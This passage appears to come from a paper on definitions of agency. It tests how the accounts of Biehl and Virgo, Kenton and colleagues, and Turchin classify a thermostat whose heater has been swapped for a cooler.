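The verdict changes in the second column where it depends on what happens to the room, but not where it depends on the thermostat's own structure or history. Biehl and Virgo's answer and that of Kenton and colleagues both stay the same after the swap. For Biehl and Virgo, the thermostat is still an agent because its response to a cold reading still makes sense given what it "believes". For Kenton and colleagues, it is still not an agent, because an agent would have noticed that the response had stopped working.

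The thermostat with a cooler still has an agent in both of Turchin's senses of the word. Something in the casing still uses a representation to switch the machine on and off, so the drawing keeps all its arrows. Only the purpose is gone, and the one sign of this in the drawing is the agent's rule, which no longer suits the machine.
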